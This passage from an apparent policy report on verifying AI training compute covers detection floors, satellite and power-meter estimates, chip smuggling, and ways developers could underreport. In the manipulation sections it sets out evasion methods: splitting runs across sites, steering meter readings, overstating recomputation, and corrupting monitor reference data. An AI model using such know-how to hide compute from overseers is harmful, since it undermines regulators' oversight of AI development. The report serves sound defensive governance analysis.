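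Sales records are better for checking the total number of chips than for checking a particular site. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue and works out how many chips of each type it could represent, since the companies do not consistently publish exact sales. Epoch AI puts most of its 90% intervals at about a factor of two from end to end. Simple bookkeeping mistakes can also matter. In April 2026, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* records, the organisation found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from another category, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 5%, or 1 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100.)

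An inspector could compare a chip register with sales and customs records to find discrepancies like those in international trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons.

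### Estimating a site from above

Epoch AI's satellite method starts with the heat that a data centre has to get rid of. Analysts identify the cooling equipment on or around the buildings, count the units and their fans, and estimate the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two further steps lead to the number of chips:

computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

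number of chips = computer power / power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. If the analysts don't know which chips a site has, they infer the type from what its owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI says that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate. In practice, its estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find. This range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference data. The factor of 1.4 in the table is a safer guide, but it applies only to the computers' power, and a mistake about the type of chip would add further error.

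Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for another type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Analysts therefore look for other evidence, such as substations, company statements and permits for backup generators. For one site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

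If an inspector had only a satellite estimate of 100,000 chips for the reference cluster, and that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true number could be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. At 40% utilisation, the extra 40,000 chips could perform 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, nearly four times the EU threshold. An authority can use satellite estimates to choose which sites to inspect or to detect a declared count that is far too low, but the estimates are too rough to complete the capacity balance.

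Public sources may also miss a site the size of the reference cluster, which would need about 70 MW, assuming 400 watts per chip and Epoch AI's general allowance for other equipment. Epoch AI warns that it can overlook data centres below 100 MW, and that many of these together could hold a significant amount of compute. It estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. An authority with legal powers to request information could probably find most of the rest, but it could not rely on public sources to do so.

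### Chips outside the declared sites

Even a perfect capacity balance covers only the sites that inspectors know about. Smuggling provides the best recent evidence of how many chips can escape official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports provide evidence for nearly 300,000.

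Earlier evidence was much thinner. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres that the Chinese authorities know about, since their owners were evading export controls, not a limit on training compute. But the estimates show how many chips can leave the legal supply chain even when a government tries to stop them. If 1% of the median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, ended up in one undeclared data centre, they could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

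Such a site could be hard to spot. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 59 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new ones before they disperse. The millions of chips already in use would be much harder to trace.

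The usual reply is that an undeclared site leaves other evidence. Its owner has to buy equipment, connect power and employ people who might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. They propose regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that a company can't tell who has reported a violation. Intelligence agencies could also intercept communications or recruit informants. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

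Such sources help but seem to miss a lot. If Epoch AI's median estimate is correct, investigators and journalists had found evidence of less than half of the smuggled chips. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers and intelligence would be, since a state could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people. Such a project may need fewer people in future if AI systems take over more of the engineering. These sources also do not give an inspector a detection probability to use in a statistical test, as a measurement with a known error would.

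A developer could also divide an unreported run between a secret site and the unexplained capacity at a declared one. If inspectors tolerated up to 10^25 unexplained operations in each place, the developer could perform almost 2 × 10^25 without exceeding either limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving each limit to prevent this. For the reference cluster, inspectors would then have to detect 5 × 10^24 unexplained operations, or about two percentage points of utilisation.

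## How large an underreport would go unnoticed

Every check described so far has some error, and a developer can hide an underreport within it. The detection floor measures how large that underreport can be. Nobody seems to have published detection floors for training compute, so the floors in this section are original calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a 5% false-alarm probability, a 95% detection probability, and errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale used in the single-run test.

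### One run and one measurement

The 3.3 rule also applies to the single-run test. With the more exact factor of 3.29, and with σ as the combined relative error of the developer's and the inspector's values, the floor is:

true compute / declared compute = e^(3.29σ)

The table gives the omitted compute as a share of the true value. The last column shows the true compute of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP if the omission is exactly at the floor.

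| Combined error σ | Omission detected half the time | Detection floor | True size of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 15% | 22% | 39% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 28% | 48% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 39% | 63% | 2.7 × 10^25 |

In the plutonium example, a sample of 20 containers was enough for a floor of about 4%. No published method for estimating compute from outside comes close to that. In the experiment with two V100 chips, the best estimator had a median error of 10.4%, equivalent to a σ of about 15%. That means a floor of about 40%, even if the developer's own figure is exact. For an inspector who knows the chip-hours but has to guess the utilisation, σ is about 28% and the floor is 60%, if the usual range of 20% to 60% covers 95% of cases.

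The developer's own error also limits what an inspector can detect. This error could have a standard deviation of about 15% or 30%, depending on how one reads the European Commission's 30% margin. Even with a perfect measurement, an inspector could then miss an underreport of up to 39% or 63%, respectively. A tighter accuracy rule would therefore improve every check, including those that need no new equipment.

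These results depend somewhat on how the errors are distributed. Burr, Krieger and colleagues warn in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (2016) that logarithms are a good substitute for percentage errors only if the relative standard deviation is no more than about 8%. Most of the σ values in the table are higher. If the inspector's percentage errors follow a bell curve instead, the floor rises from 39% to 40% for a σ of 15%, and from 63% to 66% for a σ of 30%. Occasional very large errors would raise it more, but nobody has enough data from real runs to say how common they are.

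### What more runs would add

An inspector who tests several runs by the same developer can average the results. Suppose the combined random error is 15% per run and the combined systematic error is 5%, and the developer understates every run by the same proportion. For m runs, the error of the average is:

σ = √(0.15² / m + 0.05²)

The floor is then 41% for one run, 26% for four, 20% for ten and 16% for a hundred. It can never fall below 15% because of the systematic error. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten runs, but a developer may take years to carry out ten runs near a legal threshold.

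Averaging is also the wrong test for a developer that understates only one run in ten. The nine honest results dilute the false one, so the developer would have to leave out 90% of that run's compute before the average revealed it. Testing each run separately would be better, but with a 5% false-alarm probability per run, about 40% of honest developers would be falsely accused at least once in ten runs. If the inspector lowers that probability to 0.5%, the smallest detectable underreport in a single run is 49%. Nuclear inspectors also have to choose between tests that detect many small falsifications and tests that detect a few large ones.

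### Errors that a developer can steer

All these calculations assume that errors are random, so a reading is as likely to be too high as too low. But some errors depend on things the developer controls, such as the batch size or the numbers in the matrices, and the developer can set these to make every reading too low.

In the two-chip experiment, the worst attempt to mislead the estimator produced a reading 41% below the true value. A developer that declared 41% less than it used would then match the inspector's reading exactly, and d would be zero. If s is the share by which the developer can lower the reading, the floor becomes:

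true compute / declared compute = e^(3.29σ) / (1 − s)

With a σ of 15% and an s of 41%, the developer could leave out up to 64% of the run before the inspector had a 95% chance of noticing. This may be somewhat too pessimistic, since the worst reading probably included some bad luck for the inspector. If s is 25%, the median error under the most effective attack, the 64% falls to 54%.

Testing more runs helps much less if the developer can manipulate the readings. With the same random and systematic errors as in the example above, testing ever more runs lowers the floor from 41% to 15% if nobody manipulates the readings, but only from 65% to 50% if the developer can lower every reading by 41%.

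The inspector also cannot correct for the manipulation by scaling up every reading. Multiplying by 1.7 would cancel a 41% reduction, but it would make honest developers' readings 70% too high. With a σ of 15% and the usual alarm threshold, the inspector would then accuse about 97% of honest developers.

A developer could also underreport its compute by overstating how much it recomputed, even if the inspector can count every operation the chips perform. If inspectors accepted the ratio in Scher and Thiergart's example, 1.5 hardware operations for each one that counts toward training compute, a developer that recomputed nothing could hide a third of its run. Falsely claiming to have recomputed every activation would hide 25%.

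A developer could also interfere with the data the inspector uses to estimate σ. Suppose the true σ is 15%, but irregular results from earlier runs lead the inspector to estimate 30%. The alarm threshold would then be twice as high as it should be, and the floor would rise from 39% to 52%.

Testing the method on ordinary training may not reveal such interference. When Kimpson corrupted a monitor's reference recordings, the monitor missed training hidden beside other work but still flagged more than 99.6% of the training that ran openly. An inspector who tested the monitor only on open training would have concluded that it worked. Similarly, an inspector can estimate σ from tests on honest runs, but estimating s requires tests in which someone tries to cheat.

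### How much computation a power meter could miss at a large site

The hidden-compute bound β already assumes a developer that steers as far as the chip allows. Multiplying β by the reference cluster's ceiling, 2.4 × 10^26 operations for 100,000 A100 chips over 90 days, gives a rough bound on hidden compute for a whole site. This assumes all the chips behave like the ones Kimpson and colleagues tested, and it ignores cooling and losses in the power supply.

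| What the inspector knows or assumes | β | Hidden hardware operations on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| The same, and hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Declared number format confirmed, amount actually hidden in a test | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Declared work also rerun at a known clock speed, hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.23 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
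| All four conditions met | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Even the lowest figure is above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. β = 0.059 would correspond to less than that threshold over 90 days only if the cluster had no more than about 70,000 A100s. For β = 0.41, the limit would be about 10,000.

The figures in the last column cannot be compared directly with declared training compute, because β counts every operation the hardware executes. If a hidden training run recomputed every activation, only three quarters of its operations would count as training compute. The 1.4 × 10^25 operations in the last row would amount to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, barely over the threshold. If the chips performed 1.5 operations for each one that counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

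In the test that gave 0.41, the hidden work used 8-bit integers. Kimpson and colleagues point out that integer calculations are operations but not floating-point operations. California's law counts both kinds, but the EU's definition mentions only floating-point numbers, so a hidden run that relied on integers might count towards California's threshold but not the EU's.

A real training run would also need more chip time than the formula for β allows, because the formula treats declared and hidden work as running at the chip's peak speed. Training typically reaches 20% to 60% of that speed. In the test that gave 0.41, the declared work took up 21.6% of the chip's capacity. At 40% utilisation, that work would need 54% of the cluster's chip-hours. A hidden run at the same utilisation could perform about 4.5 × 10^25 operations in the remaining hours. That is less than half of the 1.0 × 10^26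 in the table, but more than four times the EU threshold.

In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, hidden work ranged from 19% to 41% of the chip's capacity, while declared work ranged from 10% to 21.6%. The undeclared share of the chip's work was steady, at about two thirds at both ends of this range. In the largest case, their formula would have allowed hidden work of 72% of capacity, so the actual hidden work was little more than half of the theoretical limit. A more skilled attacker might hide more.

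### Combining two estimates

Averaging two independent estimates of the same run reduces the inspector's error. Suppose each estimate has an error of 20% and the developer's error is 10%. With one estimate, the floor is 52%. Averaging two lowers the inspector's error to 14% and the floor to 43%. A third estimate of the same quality would lower the floor to about 39%.

This gain depends on the estimates having different sources of error. Suppose one inspector takes chip-hours from a cloud company's bills and another works them out from a site visit and the length of the run. Each count has an error of 6%, but both inspectors assume the same utilisation, which has an error of 19%. Each estimate then has a total error of about 20%, but averaging them lowers the floor only from 52% to 51%, because averaging doesn't reduce the utilisation error they share.

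Inspectors could easily end up assuming the same utilisation. The European Commission's worked examples use 50% both for an image-generating model trained on A100s and for a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on the newer H100s. If several inspectors took their figure from the same guidelines, their estimates would agree closely, and they might mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Adding a poor estimate to a good one also achieves little. If one has an error of 5% and the other 20%, a plain average has an error of about 10%, which is worse than the good estimate alone. The best weighting gives the good estimate about 16 times as much weight, but it only reduces the error from 5% to 4.9%.

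Averaging is weaker still if the developer can manipulate one of the estimates. Suppose both have an error of 20%, but the developer can lower the energy-based one to a third of its true value, roughly as in the tests on single chips. The average then has a floor of 67%. It would be better to raise the alarm if either estimate is too high, with a false-alarm probability of 2.5% for each. The unmanipulated estimate would then put the floor at about 55%, however far the developer lowered the other one. Averaging is better if the developer manipulates neither estimate.

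The largest improvements come from checks that cover each other's gaps. Combining reruns and chip counts with a power meter leaves the developer fewer ways to hide unreported compute, even though reruns and chip counts don't provide further estimates to average.

Inspectors can also use judgement. Baker and colleagues note that it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. An inspector can't assign a σ to such a suspicion, but the risk of raising it may discourage a developer from attributing too many chip-hours to other workloads.

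### Other false-alarm rates

A false-alarm probability of 5% may be too high for an accusation that could lead to a large fine. Authorities that tested 20 honest runs a year would wrongly accuse about one developer a year. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA says that inspectors generally set the false-alarm probability very low, and it gives 1% as an example. The table shows how the floor changes with the false-alarm probability if the detection probability stays at 95%.

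| Combined error σ | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.13% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| 10% | 25% | 28% | 33% | 37% |
| 15% | 36% | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% | 63% | 70% | 75% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the floor by three to seven percentage points. Reducing σ from 15% to 10% lowers the floor by 11 points at the 5% rate, so better measurement matters more than the choice of false-alarm rate. An inspector with a σ of 10% who uses a 1% rate still has a lower floor than one with a σ of 15% who uses a 10% rate.

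Authorities could also settle for a lower detection probability. When the IAEA decides how many items to sample, it commonly aims for one of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. With a σ of 15% and 1% false alarms, an inspector would have a 90% chance of detecting a 42% omission and a 50% chance of detecting a 29% omission. Even a 50% chance of a fine might deter a company with a reputation to lose.

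Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest energy an honest operator could use, so the hidden-compute bound has no false-alarm rate to adjust. Most honest runs probably use less energy, so an inspector who tolerated a few false alarms could set a lower threshold. To work out how much lower, the inspector would need the distribution of energy per operation across real training runs, which nobody has published.

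False-alarm rates matter much less if the inspector only wants to know whether training took place. In one day of recordings, Kimpson's current monitor detected all 188 hidden bouts of training, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. It did so whether the threshold flagged 1% or 10% of the declared work used to set it. Moving the threshold made little difference because the readings for training and for declared work hardly overlapped. Compute estimates for honest and underreported runs overlap much more, because the runs differ only in size.

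### The checks side by side

The last table summarises the checks, with percentages given as shares of the true compute. They are calculated for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, and assume that the developer's honest error is 10%. For the tenfold limit, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.4 between the two paper estimates. For the job logs, the error in utilisation is 25%, which is the spread between the main stages of the larger Apertus 1.5 model. The capacity balance figure assumes that all chip-hours go to training and that the assumed utilisation is typically off by five percentage points. The signed counts figure assumes that a deceptive developer claims to have recomputed every activation but recomputed none.

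| Check | Who supplies the data | Main source of error | Missed if nobody manipulates the evidence | Missed if the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paper estimates with a tenfold limit | Developer | Limit far above the normal disagreement | 94%, if the mistake affects only one estimate | Any amount |
| Cloud company's records and a typical utilisation | Cloud company | Utilisation | 62% | Any training passed off as other work |
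| Job logs and utilisation measured in one stage | Developer | Utilisation | 59% | Any amount |
| Reruns of 300 random segments | Developer, with reruns by the inspector | Sampling | 1% of the recorded segments | Any training left out of the records |
| Power meter alone | Inspector | Energy per operation | 45% | About two thirds |
| Power meter with all four conditions met | Inspector, with reruns of the declared work | Overhead power | Less than the figure on the right | 11% of hardware operations, if declared work fills 40% of capacity |
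| Chip count and capacity balance | Inspector for the chips, developer for their use | Utilisation | 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the reference cluster | Any training passed off as other work or moved to an undeclared site |
| Signed operation counts (not yet in use) | Meters inside the chips | Recomputation | 28% | 46% |
| Monitor for training activity | Inspector | Reference recordings | No estimate of compute | No estimate of compute |
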